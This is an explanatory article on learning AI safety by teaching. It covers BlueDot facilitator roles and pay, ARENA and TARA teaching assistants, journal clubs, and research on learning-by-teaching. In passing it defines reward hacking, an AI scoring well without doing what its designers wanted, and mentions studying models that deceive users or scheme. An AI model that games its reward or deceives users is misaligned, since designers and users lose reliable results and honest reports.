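# Learning AI safety by teaching it: reading groups, journal clubs, facilitating and assisting on courses

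## What the teaching roles involve and who can take them

Learning by teaching means learning a subject by preparing to explain it and then explaining it. People who enter AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, often hear that they should teach early by presenting a paper, leading a reading group, facilitating a course, or working as a teaching assistant on a technical bootcamp. Participants benefit, but part of the appeal is that teachers expect to understand the subject better afterwards. Whether research would be a better use of the same hours depends partly on what the roles involve and how much a person must already know to get one.

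BlueDot Impact runs free online courses on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, in which small groups read set texts and meet over video to discuss them. According to its *About us* page, it began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge and has since trained more than 10,000 people. Cambridge Effective Altruism, a non-profit that helped students there pursue careers with a large social benefit, ran the early courses as the AGI Safety Fundamentals programme. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The programme's team founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022.

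The other organisation is ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a five-week bootcamp in London whose first week is optional. It takes about thirty participants at a time and teaches the machine learning engineering needed for technical safety research, from building a small language model to testing models for dangerous abilities.

### The four roles

A journal club is a reading group in which one member presents a research paper and the others question it. Most of the presenter's work comes beforehand. At the machine learning journal club at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, the organisers announce a paper two weeks ahead, and one person reads it in depth and prepares five to ten slides or a short blackboard talk. AI safety clubs work similarly. One club, listed on BlueDot Impact's event page *AI Safety Evals*, meets online every week to discuss evaluations, the tests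 that researchers use to find out what AI models can and will do. The presenter has up to 20 minutes, and discussion takes 40. At the *Paper Presentations Club* of the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), the talk lasts 30 to 40 minutes, with as much time again for questions, and the club puts the recording on YouTube. *How to run a high-energy reading group* mentions members of a biosecurity group who spent anywhere from 4 to 20 hours preparing a short talk.

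In an ordinary reading group, everyone reads the same text. The leader chooses readings and questions in advance, keeps the conversation moving, and afterwards decides what the group should read next. Many reading groups are part of university groups, which are student-run AI safety organisations that offer introductory courses and events on campus. A leader there may find much of the preparation already done. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* describes how leaders at the Harvard and MIT groups worked from a guide with suggested discussion times, points to raise, and advice on which readings to drop if necessary.

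A facilitator leads a small discussion group on a course, mainly by asking questions rather than lecturing. The course organisers supply the readings and a plan for each session, so the facilitator prepares by learning the material well enough to press people on it. A biosecurity facilitator at BlueDot Impact described a weekly routine on the organisation's blog. Two days before a session, the facilitator reminds participants to prepare. The facilitator also does the readings, annotates a private copy of the session plan and writes out answers to the exercises. During the call, the facilitator mostly keeps time, calls on people in turn and drops into breakout rooms, occasionally interrupting someone who talks for more than a minute or two. Afterwards, the facilitator asks for feedback and revises the written answers based on the discussion. For someone who hopes to learn from the role, the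 written answers are probably the most valuable part, since a facilitator could easily run a passable session without them.

On a technical course, a teaching assistant (TA) helps participants through exercises, answers their questions and debugs their code. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), a 14-week programme for the Asia-Pacific region that uses ARENA's curriculum, published an unusually complete job description for its March 2026 round, TARA's *Teaching Assistant*. Each TA prepares and gives a one-hour lecture on Saturday morning. For the rest of the seven-and-a-half-hour day, participants write code in pairs while the TA checks in with them over Slack and joins a video call when a pair gets stuck. During the week, the TA spends about two and a half more hours preparing, answering written questions and dealing with technical faults. Towards the end of the course, the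 TA comments on participants' project proposals and finished projects. Each TA looks after about 26 people, spread over two or three cities.

### How BlueDot's facilitator role changed

In December 2021, a keen newcomer could plausibly become a facilitator. *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals Programme* (Jamie B, 2021) offered £800 to people who would lead a group from January to March 2022. Cambridge EA wanted facilitators who were excited and knowledgeable about AI alignment or governance, knew at least half of the readings or concepts in one of the two curricula, and had about four hours a week for eight weeks. They didn't need experience of facilitating, because the organisers would train them and send discussion prompts each week. The organisers also needed a lot of facilitators, which may explain these requirements. The summer 2021 round had used 30 for 170 participants,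 and the organisers expected more applicants this time.

The requirements for facilitators became stricter within a year. In *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, the newly founded BlueDot Impact invited people with experience of working on AI alignment to apply to facilitate its February to April 2023 course. A later recruitment page, AI Safety Fundamentals' *Why facilitate?*, explicitly required familiarity with the curriculum and previous work in a relevant area such as machine learning research, public policy or corporate governance. Past research on AI safety was an advantage but optional. The role had also grown to 14 weeks at about five hours a week, including facilitator training before the course and check-ins during participants' final projects, and BlueDot paid £1,180 for one group.

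The pay on that page works out to about £17 an hour, based on five hours a week for 14 weeks, or 70 hours. BlueDot, using data from previous facilitators, put the effective rate at £27 to £40 an hour, depending on how familiar they already were with the material and how many groups they took. BlueDot paid £80 for a single discussion week, so facilitators who spent more time studying earned less per hour. A facilitator who spent the suggested two hours rereading the curriculum, two in discussion and one on other tasks earned £16 an hour. To earn £40 an hour, a facilitator could spend only two hours on the whole week, which is the length of the discussion alone.

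By 2024 BlueDot was also trying to have fewer facilitators teach more groups each. Its facilitators typically took one or two groups, but BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Teaching Fellow* advertised part-time to full-time contracts for people who would take five to ten. Fellows would work 15 to 30 hours a week for 16 weeks, help improve the curriculum, and earn £4,900 to £9,600 a round. BlueDot's reason was that facilitators with several groups tended to teach better and give more useful feedback on the course. That is good for participants, but teaching the same material repeatedly is less useful to someone who wants to learn it for the first time.

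BlueDot's current terms, set out in BlueDot Impact's *Facilitate our courses*, are stricter still. Applicants need knowledge that "goes well beyond our curriculum" and experience of relevant work, such as research, governance or building up the field. They should also be able to challenge participants, spot the most promising and help them into jobs. BlueDot lists having no direct experience in AI safety or governance among the things that do not work. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* promises participants that "an AI safety expert" will lead every discussion.

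BlueDot pays facilitators $250 per session, based on three hours of preparation and two of discussion at $50 an hour. The technical course has six sessions, so leading one group takes about 30 hours and earns $1,500. For each further group, BlueDot pays $150 per session, assuming the facilitator has already prepared. A second group on the same course therefore adds $900 and at least 12 hours of discussion. Facilitators can also hold up to four mentoring calls per group with standout participants, at $50 each, so they can earn up to $1,700 from one group. (An earlier copy of the listing, BlueDot Impact's *Facilitator*, gave the same fees per session but valued mentoring at $250, the pay for one session.) The AGI Strategy course, BlueDot's general introduction, has five sessions, so leading one group takes 25 hours and earns $1,250.

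| | Early 2022 round | Later page | Current page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge wanted | At least half of the readings or concepts | Familiarity with the curriculum | Well beyond the curriculum |
| Experience wanted | None in facilitating | Past work in a relevant area | Relevant work, such as research or governance |
| Time for one group | 8 weeks, about 32 hours | 14 weeks, about 70 hours | 6 sessions, about 30 hours |
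| Pay for one group | £800 | £1,180 | $1,500 |
| Pay per hour at the stated time | £25 | About £17 | $50 |

A facilitator's three hours of preparation is about the same as a participant's, since BlueDot expects participants to spend two to three hours reading and writing before each discussion. A facilitator who already knows the field can use that time to reread the texts and think about the exercises. Someone new to the arguments would struggle to understand them much better than the participants do. However, BlueDot may apply its criteria with some flexibility. The biosecurity facilitator who described the weekly routine is a doctor and former management consultant who was still moving back into biosecurity work at the time.

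### Who works as a teaching assistant

ARENA 8.0, the latest round whose staffing ARENA has reported, ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026 and had four TAs for the 26 participants who finished. David Quarel returned as head TA and had also written new course material on reinforcement learning, the training of models by reward. ARENA called the other three, Nicky Pochinkov, Bart Jaworski and Callum McDougall, a rotating cast, although Pochinkov was there every week and also ran the computing infrastructure. McDougall founded ARENA and works at Google DeepMind. Participants could call any of the TAs over with a "summon TA" function in Slack.

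This work seems unsuited to someone still learning the basics. Even so, participants praised the TAs for admitting the limits of their own understanding, so the questions sometimes reached the edge of what an expert knew. For its next round, held in October and November 2026, ARENA invited TA applications from people with "particular expertise" in topics on the curriculum. It promised good pay without naming a rate.

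TARA's requirements are lower, and a recent learner could meet them. Its TAs must have completed most or all of the ARENA curriculum, program well in Python and PyTorch (a standard software library for neural networks), and have some experience of explaining technical ideas. Alignment research experience is a bonus. In *Zac Broeren's quick takes*, Broeren (2026) advertised the job for TARA's second round of 2026 at A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week. ARENA publishes its materials and keeps a Slack group for people who study them alone, so an applicant could in principle qualify without attending the bootcamp. This route matters because 571 people applied for ARENA 8.0.

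### What a beginner can still do

The most accessible way to facilitate is to start a group. Landes (2026) set out BlueDot's rules in February in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, and called independent versions of its courses "largely permissionless". Anyone may use a BlueDot curriculum to run sessions with friends, colleagues or a student society. BlueDot shares its discussion documents and facilitator templates. It will not run its facilitator training for outside groups, but it has put the training's readings, exercises and session plans online. Organisers must credit BlueDot and market the course under their own name. They may not call it a BlueDot course or issue certificates for completing one.

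Landes required the leader of an official BlueDot cohort to have facilitated for BlueDot before or to have "deep existing context" in the field. BlueDot would pay its normal rate, but every participant had to pass its usual application review, and the cohort could not go ahead if too few people from the area passed. The copy of the rules on BlueDot's blog, BlueDot Impact's *Running versions of our courses (2026)* (2026), no longer includes the passage on official cohorts, so it is unclear whether BlueDot still offers them. The terms for independent versions remain, and BlueDot now invites organisers with a particularly talented group to apply for a grant towards a venue, snacks or a stipend. Without a grant, the work is unpaid unless the organiser finds money elsewhere.

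AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course* is a current example. One facilitator and 10 to 12 participants follow BlueDot's curriculum, meeting in person for three hours on five Monday evenings from 23 November to 21 December 2026. The organisers say it is their own course, not an official BlueDot cohort. The group also built a technical counterpart, *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals*, in which participants work through parts of ARENA's materials on 14 Saturdays with an instructor on hand. Leading a course like that would still take real skill in machine learning.

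Presenting at a journal club is a smaller commitment. The weekly journal club at Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative (2025) is open to people at all levels, though it warns that some papers need more technical background than others. The online club on evaluations, which BlueDot sponsors but does not run, lets any attendee volunteer to present. The AI Safety Evals Reading Group's public log shows 30 sessions between 13 January and 4 August 2026. Researchers presented their own work at nine of them, the host or co-host led ten, and other volunteers led the remaining eleven.

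## The case for teaching in order to learn, and the experiments that test it

BlueDot's facilitators usually know the subject before they start, but many expect to learn from the role. AI Safety Fundamentals' recruitment page said that most facilitators "still end up learning a lot". Participants bring new ideas and ask questions that take thought, and facilitators had often gained insights by looking into the ones they couldn't answer immediately. A student who ran an eight-week course in Christchurch, New Zealand, did not feel ready at the start. The course used BlueDot's materials and drew about nine people a week, mostly from computer science. After about 150 hours of work, the student reported learning a great deal from teaching. Mitchell Reynolds, another facilitator, took on the role partly to solidify his own understanding.

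It is hard to tell from these accounts how much the teaching itself helped. Anyone who spends 150 hours on a subject will learn a lot about it, and BlueDot was trying to recruit people. A better test compares people who teach material with similar people who only study it, and psychologists have run many experiments roughly like this.

### Why teaching might help

The review *Learning by Teaching* (Fiorella, 2023) divides teaching into three stages: preparing to teach, explaining, and interacting with the people taught. Each could help the teacher learn in a different way.

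People may study differently when they expect to teach, a condition psychologists call teaching expectancy. In an experiment by Nestojko and colleagues, which Fiorella describes, college students read passages expecting either to teach them or to take a test. Both groups then took the same tests. Those who had expected to teach recalled more of the passages, in a more organised way, and did better on questions about the main ideas. This makes sense, since anyone planning a lesson has to decide what matters most and what should come first.

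The protégé effect is the finding that people put more effort into material, and often learn it better, when they learn it in order to teach someone. In a study by Chase and colleagues, students who taught a computer character spent more time on learning activities than students who used the same kind of character as an avatar. However, Kobayashi (2019), in *Interactivity*, found the evidence on motivation limited and mixed. In one early experiment, students who expected to teach face to face were more interested in the material than students who expected a test, but several later experiments did not replicate this. The prospect of teaching can also be stressful. Fiorella cites a study by Renkl in which students who prepared to teach probability problems reported high anxiety and learned no more than the others.

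Explaining makes the teacher recall the material and put it in order. Recall strengthens memory by itself, and Koh and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of teaching comes from this. Some students taught a lesson on the Doppler effect to a camera from memory, others taught it with notes, and others recalled it without teaching. On a later comprehension test, those who had taught from memory and those who had only recalled the lesson did about equally well, and both groups clearly beat those who had taught with notes. A journal club presenter who reads from detailed slides may therefore lose much of the benefit.

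Explaining seems to help more than recall when the material is harder. In an experiment by Lachner, Hoogerheide and colleagues (*Learning-by-Teaching Without Audience Presence or Interaction*, 2021), students read a simple text and a complex one on immunology. Explaining the complex text prepared them better than recalling it for questions that required applying what they had read. There was no difference between explaining and recalling the simple text. AI safety papers are probably closer to the complex text.

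The last stage is interaction. A participant's question can expose a gap in the teacher's understanding, and whether the teacher repairs it depends on how they respond. Roscoe and Chi, whose work Fiorella summarises, distinguish knowledge-telling, in which a tutor restates or summarises the material, from knowledge-building, in which the tutor checks their own understanding, draws inferences and connects the material to what they already know. Suppose a facilitator is explaining reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. They would be knowledge-telling if they repeated the definition from the reading, and knowledge-building if they worked out an answer when someone asked why the designers can't simply correct the reward.

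Students who teach tend to just restate the material unless something prompts them to do more. Roscoe and Chi's tutors did more knowledge-building when their tutees asked questions that required inferences. In a study by Fukaya, preparing to teach helped only the students who were inclined to connect the material to what they already knew. Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is Learning by Teaching Other Students Effective?*, compared five explanations for the benefits of teaching. He found some evidence that teachers learn by building knowledge and by monitoring their own understanding, but very limited or mixed evidence for motivation, recall, and producing explanations as such.

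### How large the effect is

*Learning by Preparing-to-Teach and Teaching* (Kobayashi, 2019) combined 28 studies. Students who prepared to teach scored, on average, 0.35 standard deviations higher (Hedges' g) than students who studied without expecting to teach. When students both prepared and taught, the advantage was 0.56. That advantage held for both surface and deep learning, and after a delay.

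Kobayashi (2024), in *Interactive Learning Effects of Preparing to Teach and Teaching*, then combined 39 studies to find out whether people need to know in advance that they will teach. Students who studied expecting to teach, and then taught, outscored students who only studied by 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.63). Students who taught without having expected to showed no measurable gain (-0.02, interval -0.14 to 0.11). In a further 14 studies, both groups studied expecting to teach, but only one group taught, and it scored 0.38 higher. So teaching adds to the benefit of preparing, but it seems to do little for people who haven't prepared to teach.

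Suppose that students who only study average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 15, and that their scores follow a bell curve. An effect of 0.48 raises the average by 0.48 × 15, or about 7 points, so students who teach average about 67. On the bell curve, that puts the average student who teaches at about the 68th percentile of those who only study. This is a useful gain, but the groups still overlap a lot. If both groups' scores are equally spread out, a randomly chosen student who teaches would outscore a randomly chosen student who only studies only about 63% of the time.

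Two other meta-analyses cover activities closer to what course staff do. *Do students learn what they teach when generating teaching materials for others?* (Ribosa and Duran, 2022) combined 23 articles on students who made teaching materials and found an overall effect of just 0.17. These students learned more than students given weak alternatives, such as ordinary classwork, but not significantly more than students doing activities that researchers already expected to help. Making text was also much less effective than making visual or audio-visual material. Someone who volunteers to write a reading guide probably won't learn much more from it than from another good way of studying.

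Tutoring did better. *An updated meta-analysis on the effect of peer tutoring* combined 16 articles on students who tutored other students in schools, colleges or universities, and estimated the tutors' own gain at 0.43, or 0.38 after a correction for unpublished results. Tutors at secondary school gained more than those at university. The total amount of tutoring made no significant difference, but 16 articles are too few to rule one out.

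| Comparison | Evidence | Effect size | Average teacher's percentile in the comparison group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing to teach, against studying | 28 studies in all | 0.35 | 64th | Kobayashi, 2019 |
| Preparing and teaching, against studying | 28 studies in all | 0.56 | 71st | Kobayashi, 2019 |
| Teaching after expecting to, against studying | 39 studies in all | 0.48 | 68th | Kobayashi, 2024 |
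| Teaching without expecting to, against studying | 39 studies in all | -0.02 | 49th | Kobayashi, 2024 |
| Preparing and teaching, against preparing only | 14 studies | 0.38 | 65th | Kobayashi, 2024 |
| Making teaching materials, against other activities | 23 articles | 0.17 | 57th | Ribosa and Duran |
| Tutoring other students, against not tutoring | 16 articles | 0.43 | 67th | *An updated meta-analysis on the effect of peer tutoring* |

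The effects also vary a lot between studies. *Anticipating Potential Tutees' Failures in Understanding* (Kobayashi, 2023) notes that about three-quarters of the variation in Kobayashi's 2019 results on preparation came from real differences between studies rather than chance. In studies of Japanese students alone, the effect of expecting to teach was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Asking questions instead of explaining

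In most experiments, students explain something, often to a camera. But a facilitator spends most of a session asking questions and responding to people, so it matters whether a live audience helps the teacher learn.

Teaching face to face probably helps the teacher learn more than teaching through a video or written explanation. In *Interactivity*, Kobayashi reanalysed his 2019 data and found that preparing to teach face to face had an effect of 0.50, against 0.27 for preparing a video or written explanation. For students who also went on to teach, the total effect was 0.84 face to face and 0.48 indirectly. The 0.84 comes from only four groups of students, so the true figure could easily be lower. Kobayashi found just two experiments that compared live and recorded teaching directly, and the live teachers learned more in both.

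One of the two, by Roscoe and Chi, also included students who explained a text about the human eye to themselves. These students outscored the live tutors by 1.13 standard deviations and the students who taught on video by 1.64, according to Lachner and colleagues. Roscoe and Chi had not told the tutors beforehand that they would teach, which may have put them at a disadvantage. In other experiments, where students could prepare, those who explained to another person learned more than those who explained to themselves. Still, explaining to oneself is a serious alternative to teaching, and it doesn't require finding a group or arranging a time.

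Kobayashi has also tested two kinds of preparation that resemble a facilitator's. In Kobayashi (2022), *Learning by Preparing Pedagogical Questions*, 180 first-year undergraduates had 15 minutes with a short text about the "procrastination equation", a formula for why people put things off. One group wrote three questions, with model answers, to guide another student through the text. A second group wrote questions for their own use. A third prepared to explain the text on video, without notes. All three groups then took a comprehension test before anyone had taught.

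The students who prepared an explanation averaged 8.3 points. Those who wrote questions for another student averaged 6.9, about half a standard deviation lower, and did no better than those who wrote questions for themselves. They reported checking their own understanding more often than the explainers did, but this had no clear link to their scores. Kobayashi suggests that writing everything down left them too little time for the whole text, and that many of their questions covered only part of it. He did not include a group that only studied, so writing questions may have helped a little or even hindered learning. A facilitator who wants to learn a text should probably practise explaining all of it before working on discussion questions. Writing out answers to the exercises was useful for the biosecurity facilitator, but the answers may have covered only part of the readings.

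In the 2023 experiment, 88 undergraduates prepared to explain a statistical idea to high-school students. Half of them first predicted where the learners would get stuck. This group averaged 4.0 correct answers out of 8, against 3.4 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kobayashi found a significant benefit only after adjusting for how much of the text the students' notes covered and how much they added to it. He concluded that predicting learners' difficulties helps, but the evidence is weak. The students wrote those notes after receiving their instructions, so adjusting for them undermines the random assignment that made the two groups comparable. The study was also too small to detect a modest effect reliably.

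### How far the results apply to AI safety

Many of these experiments gave students a short text or lesson, a few minutes to prepare, and a comprehension test on the same day or about a week later. Facilitating a course could have a larger benefit because, as Kobayashi points out, teachers outside the laboratory may know their students better, feel more responsible for them and teach them repeatedly. A facilitator who meets the same eight people every week also has a strong reason to do the readings properly.

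Other differences probably reduce it. The students in Kobayashi's 2022 experiment had never heard of the procrastination equation, but BlueDot's facilitators have usually met the arguments before and may gain more from an unexpected question than from rereading. Many of the comparison groups did little more than study, whereas people entering AI safety could use the time they would spend teaching to do exercises or research.

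Another problem is that the tests use comprehension questions, which have right answers, while much of AI safety consists of open questions, and a newcomer eventually needs to choose a good problem and design a way to investigate it. The most relevant study, *Graduate Students' Teaching Experiences Improve Their Methodological Research Skills* (Feldon and colleagues, 2011), examined skills of this kind in 95 science graduate students in the first three years of their degrees. Of these, 49 both taught and did research, and 46 only did research. Those who taught either assisted on undergraduate courses or worked with middle-school science teachers. Every student wrote a research proposal in the autumn and revised it by late spring, and raters scored both versions on ten skills.

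The students who taught improved more on two of the ten skills, writing testable hypotheses and designing experiments. Feldon and colleagues describe the effects as medium, but report them as 0.40 and 0.48 in the text and as 0.58 and 0.63 in the graph captions. They argue that helping students investigate many problems gives a teacher practice in framing hypotheses and planning studies. Research assistants often join a project after someone else has made those decisions.

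This is encouraging, but one study of this size isn't conclusive. Feldon and colleagues did not randomly assign students to teach. They adjusted for research experience, scientific reasoning and the quality of the first proposal, but the students who taught may have differed from the others in other ways, such as motivation. Testing ten skills also makes a false positive more likely. Under a strict correction for ten tests, the result for experimental design would still be significant, but the result for hypotheses would fall just short.

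Later researchers don't seem to have repeated the test. *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development* (Feldon, Litson and colleagues, 2019) followed 336 biology PhD students for four years and measured similar skills, but it focused on mentoring and how lab work was divided. Students were more likely to improve steadily if postdocs took an active part in lab discussions. *Beyond technical mastery* (McCain and Roksa, 2023) reviews what helps doctoral students develop research skills and cites only one study on teaching, the 2011 paper.

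Other studies of graduate students suggest that teaching at least does little harm. Shortlidge and Eddy (2018), in *The trade-off between graduate student research and teaching*, surveyed 338 PhD students in the life sciences. Those with more training in teaching methods felt slightly better prepared for research and had published no less. However, the students volunteered for the survey and rated their own preparation, and training in how to teach is different from teaching. Bettinger, Long and Taylor (2016), in *When inputs are outputs*, found that graduate students who taught more often finished their degrees earlier, but this is weak evidence about what they learned.

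*Developing ambitious biology teaching practices to become a better research scientist* (Strimaitis and Southerland, 2016) tested 12 undergraduate teaching assistants before and after they taught a semester of biology labs built around real investigations. Their knowledge of biology improved, and they sorted problems by underlying principle more as an expert would. The study reported no comparison group, so the assistants might have improved anyway during a semester of studying biology.

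If Feldon and colleagues are right about why teaching helped, the benefit depends on what the participants are doing. The graduate students in their study were helping other people investigate questions. On an AI safety course, the nearest equivalent is commenting on participants' projects, as TARA's teaching assistants do. Leading a discussion of set readings gives much less practice in designing research, even if the facilitator comes to know the texts well.

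## How organizers advise running groups, and what the leader gets from each format

Organisers usually choose a format to get participants to turn up, read and talk. But the format also affects how much the leader prepares and explains, and so how much the leader is likely to learn.

Organisers from 13 university AI safety groups have pooled their opinions on what works. After an online meeting, seven groups each wrote about two pages on how they ran things. About 15 organisers then met at a workshop called OASIS 3.0, where they voted on 21 claims and discussed eight, mainly the more controversial ones. The organisers called their conclusions rough early guesses, which seems right because they were voting on their opinions and had not measured results.

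### Reading during the session

In one of the clearest votes, nine organisers agreed that participants should do the reading during the session instead of at home, two disagreed, and nobody wanted to discuss it further. The main reason for agreeing was that many participants don't read the texts properly at home. People who read together also have the text fresh in their minds when they discuss it. Many groups, perhaps most, still set the reading as homework. A group at the University of Buenos Aires found that most participants did the reading but almost none did the exercises. It now splits participants at the start of each session, so that those who did the work go straight to open questions while the others hear a short summary.

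When participants read during the session, the leader may be the only person who has prepared. A leader who reads the texts beforehand and plans the questions will probably study them more carefully than one who first reads them in the session, since people who expect to teach tend to learn more. In the Harvard and MIT groups, slower readers took about one and a half times as long as faster ones, so leaders also had to decide when to start the discussion. Managing this is good practice in running a meeting, but it teaches the leader little about AI safety.

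In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh describe several formats they tried at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. Their introductory course met for two hours a week, with dinner and no homework. Groups of six to eight people read the textbook *AI Safety Atlas* silently for about an hour, then talked for about an hour. In the first term, 58 people applied and the organisers accepted 32. Only one of the 32 wanted to facilitate the following term, so someone keen to lead at a university may not face much competition.

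Leading the UBC policy reading group took more work. The organisers didn't have facilitators for a full governance course, so they ran a weekly drop-in session that averaged about five people. The leaders spent two to four hours each week choosing a reading and writing a plan. They often picked topics that interested them. Early sessions covered the California governor's veto of an AI safety bill and the European Union's AI Act.

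Leading a group where the leader chooses the reading probably suits a newcomer better than leading the introductory course, because the leader has to find a good text and work out what is worth asking about it. Lucy and Josh don't consider organising the most efficient use of an experienced researcher's time. They advise running programmes that help the organisers themselves learn, such as an informal group on papers they already meant to read.

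### Coding programmes

At OASIS, organisers voted 6 to 2 that university groups should run bootcamps such as ARENA as a few long, intense coding sessions rather than short weekly meetings. They were less sure whether student groups should run bootcamps at all, voting only 5 to 3.5 against the claim that bootcamps demand too much commitment to be worthwhile.

UBC's version fell in between. Fifteen people, chosen from 26 applicants, worked through ARENA's materials on seven Thursday evenings, from 5pm to 9pm. After 28 hours they had got about halfway through Chapter 0, the first chapter. Justice, the computer science PhD student who ran the programme, believed other university groups usually got halfway through Chapter 1, but they met for eight hours a week. His participants arrived tired after a day of lectures, and he would have preferred eight hours on a Saturday or Sunday.

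Justice had worked through the curriculum on his own before the programme began, so he had probably already done most of his learning. He still found the sessions useful for reviewing practical fundamentals, more useful than assisting on an ordinary university course would have been. The participants mostly worked alone and soon reached different points in the exercises, so he had to deal with a range of problems. But a group that gets only halfway through the first chapter won't ask its assistant much about the later ones. An assistant who wants to learn about safety research, and not just revise basic machine learning, should check how far the group is likely to get.

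### Presenting at a journal club

A journal club presenter does more explaining than most other leaders. *Ten Simple Rules for a Bioinformatics Journal Club* (Lonsdale, Sietsma Penington and colleagues, 2016) advises choosing a paper that the presenter respects enough to criticise. It also warns against long papers and suggests that a dense paper should at least be short. *Perception of journal club seminars by medical doctoral students* (Taverna, Bucher and colleagues, 2022) describes a club in Munich where the speaker sends the paper out at least a week ahead.

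The presenter then reads the paper closely and tries to reproduce its main argument or figure. For a theoretical paper, the presenter could write out the premises and conclusion from memory. For an experiment, they could redraw the most important graph and explain where each number comes from, or run a small version of the experiment. This shows the presenter which parts of the reasoning they could follow while reading but can't reconstruct.

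At the session, a Munich speaker presents for 15 to 20 minutes and then leads a discussion of about the same length. The organisers discourage PowerPoint so that the talk doesn't feel like a lecture. Speaking from memory should also help the presenter learn. Lonsdale and colleagues suggest bringing a list of questions in case the conversation stalls.

Most evidence on journal clubs comes from medicine and concerns the group as a whole. *The use of journal clubs to teach evidence-based medicine to health professionals* (Ilic, de Voogt and Oldroyd, 2020) combined five randomised trials with 378 participants. People in journal clubs scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on knowledge than people taught in other ways, but the 95% confidence interval ran from -0.09 to 0.39, so there may be no difference. We can learn little about presenters from this result, because only one or two people present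 at a typical session and even a large benefit to them could disappear in the group's average.

In *The impact of journal clubs on postgraduate medical education in China*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked presenters what they had gained. More than half of the 151 students who had presented said they had got better at searching the literature. Students may not judge their own progress accurately, and the survey had no comparison group. Only 43% of those who attended journal clubs reported a positive attitude to listening, so a presenter can't rely on the audience for difficult questions.

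Giving everyone something to prepare is one way to get better questions. Fu, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Education Research*, compared two formats with trainee neurologists in Los Angeles. In two sessions, one trainee presented the paper, and in the other two, each year group prepared answers to questions about one section of it. Scores rose by about 23 percentage points when the trainees shared the preparation and by 5 when one person presented. But the researchers collected only 12 final tests from the shared sessions and seven from the others, and the sessions used different papers. The improvement was almost entirely in applying the results to patients, with no clear difference in understanding research methods. The study didn't measure what the presenters themselves learned.

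Alec Jacobson and Colin Raffel divided up the work further in their graduate computer science seminars. Everyone read the same paper, but each student took one of seven roles, which changed from week to week. For example, a "reviewer" wrote a full peer review, an "academic researcher" proposed a follow-up project, and a "hacker" programmed a small version of the method. The teachers did little outside class besides choosing and reading the papers and assigning roles. Students praised the course in their evaluations, and both teachers thought the discussions were deeper than in ordinary seminars, but the teachers didn't test what anyone learned. Someone who starts a group like this should take a role too, because members who prepare one may learn more than a leader who doesn't.

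Ninell, who organised an AI safety reading group in Berkeley in the summer of 2022, used a simpler set of roles, including a summariser and someone to come up with questions. The roles worked well for getting people to read and talk. The groups rotated them every week, which helped because some roles took more time than others.

In another format, participants don't need to read anything beforehand. *Exploring neurology resident experiences with a no-prep journal club* describes hour-long sessions in which the leader presents a patient's case and a research question, and small groups design a study to answer it. The leader then reveals what the researchers did and found. Of these formats, this is probably the closest to the teaching that seemed to improve graduate students' research proposals, because the leader helps other people design studies. An AI safety group could do the same with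 a paper on whether models deceive their users, with the leader withholding the method until everyone has proposed a test.

### Rotating presenters or keeping one leader

Some AI safety groups share the presenting widely. The schedule in Inversion Lab for AI Safety's *AI Safety Readings* lists eight presenters for nine sessions between February and April 2026, on subjects such as interpretability and scheming. In the *AISafety.com Reading Group*, by contrast, the host summarises the paper for about 20 minutes each time, and the group then discusses it.

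Suppose a club has six members and meets 12 times. Preparing a talk takes eight hours, and reading a paper without presenting it takes two. Each talk lasts 20 minutes.

| | Each member, if presenters rotate | Leader, if one person always presents | Each other member, if one person always presents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks given | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Hours preparing talks | 16 | 96 | 0 |
| Hours reading for other sessions | 20 | 0 | 24 |
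| Total hours of preparation | 36 | 96 | 24 |
| Minutes presenting | 40 | 240 | 0 |

The six members spend 216 hours preparing in either case. With a fixed leader, one person does 96 of those hours and all the presenting. Leading is an excellent way to learn for someone who can spare eight hours a week, but the others never have to explain a paper.

The gap grows if members only skim the headings when it isn't their turn to lead, as *How to run a high-energy reading group* suggests most do. Everyone in the rotating club still spends 16 hours preparing two talks, while the other five members of a club with a fixed leader may prepare almost nothing. Lonsdale and colleagues think a club works best when everyone helps choose the articles and lead the sessions. Someone who starts a club mainly to learn could compromise by giving four of the 12 talks and leaving the rest to the others. That would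 take them 48 hours, including the reading for the other sessions.

### Writing exercises

Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, learns a lot about a paper before he teaches it. When he writes a new set of exercises, he starts with something concrete, preferably code that already runs, and replicates the paper's main results in a notebook. Whenever he doesn't understand something, he works it out and writes himself an explanation. For three of ARENA's exercise sets, he did most of this in one intense weekend each. He then turns the notebook into exercises, trying to test one idea at a time and adding hints where he got stuck.

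One set of exercises covers function vectors, patterns inside a language model that represent a task such as giving a word's opposite. McDougall originally planned for students to extract a vector in one run of the model and insert it in another. He then realised the software could do both in a single run, and drew a diagram to clear up his own confusion. The diagram ended up in the set, along with a task that has students combine the two steps.

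This is much more demanding than writing a reading guide, so McDougall may benefit more than the small average that Ribosa and Duran found for making teaching materials. Most of his learning probably comes from the replication, though. A newcomer could replicate a paper without writing exercises, and planning to write them mainly gives them a reason to explain every step and notice where a student would get lost.

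### How much a leader must know

Justice thinks an assistant on an ARENA-based programme doesn't need to be an active machine learning researcher. He says someone who has completed the notebooks and knows PyTorch well should be able to do it, which is close to what TARA asks of its teaching assistants. His own background did help him answer questions and explain the wider context, though. The organisers surveyed around OASIS sounded more cautious, warning that bootcamps take significant skill, particularly for debugging participants' code, and that a group should run one only if an organiser is confident of doing this.

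These views are fairly compatible, since finishing the notebooks involves a lot of debugging. But Justice had also taken part in MATS, an AI safety research training programme, so his experience doesn't show how someone with only the minimum would manage.

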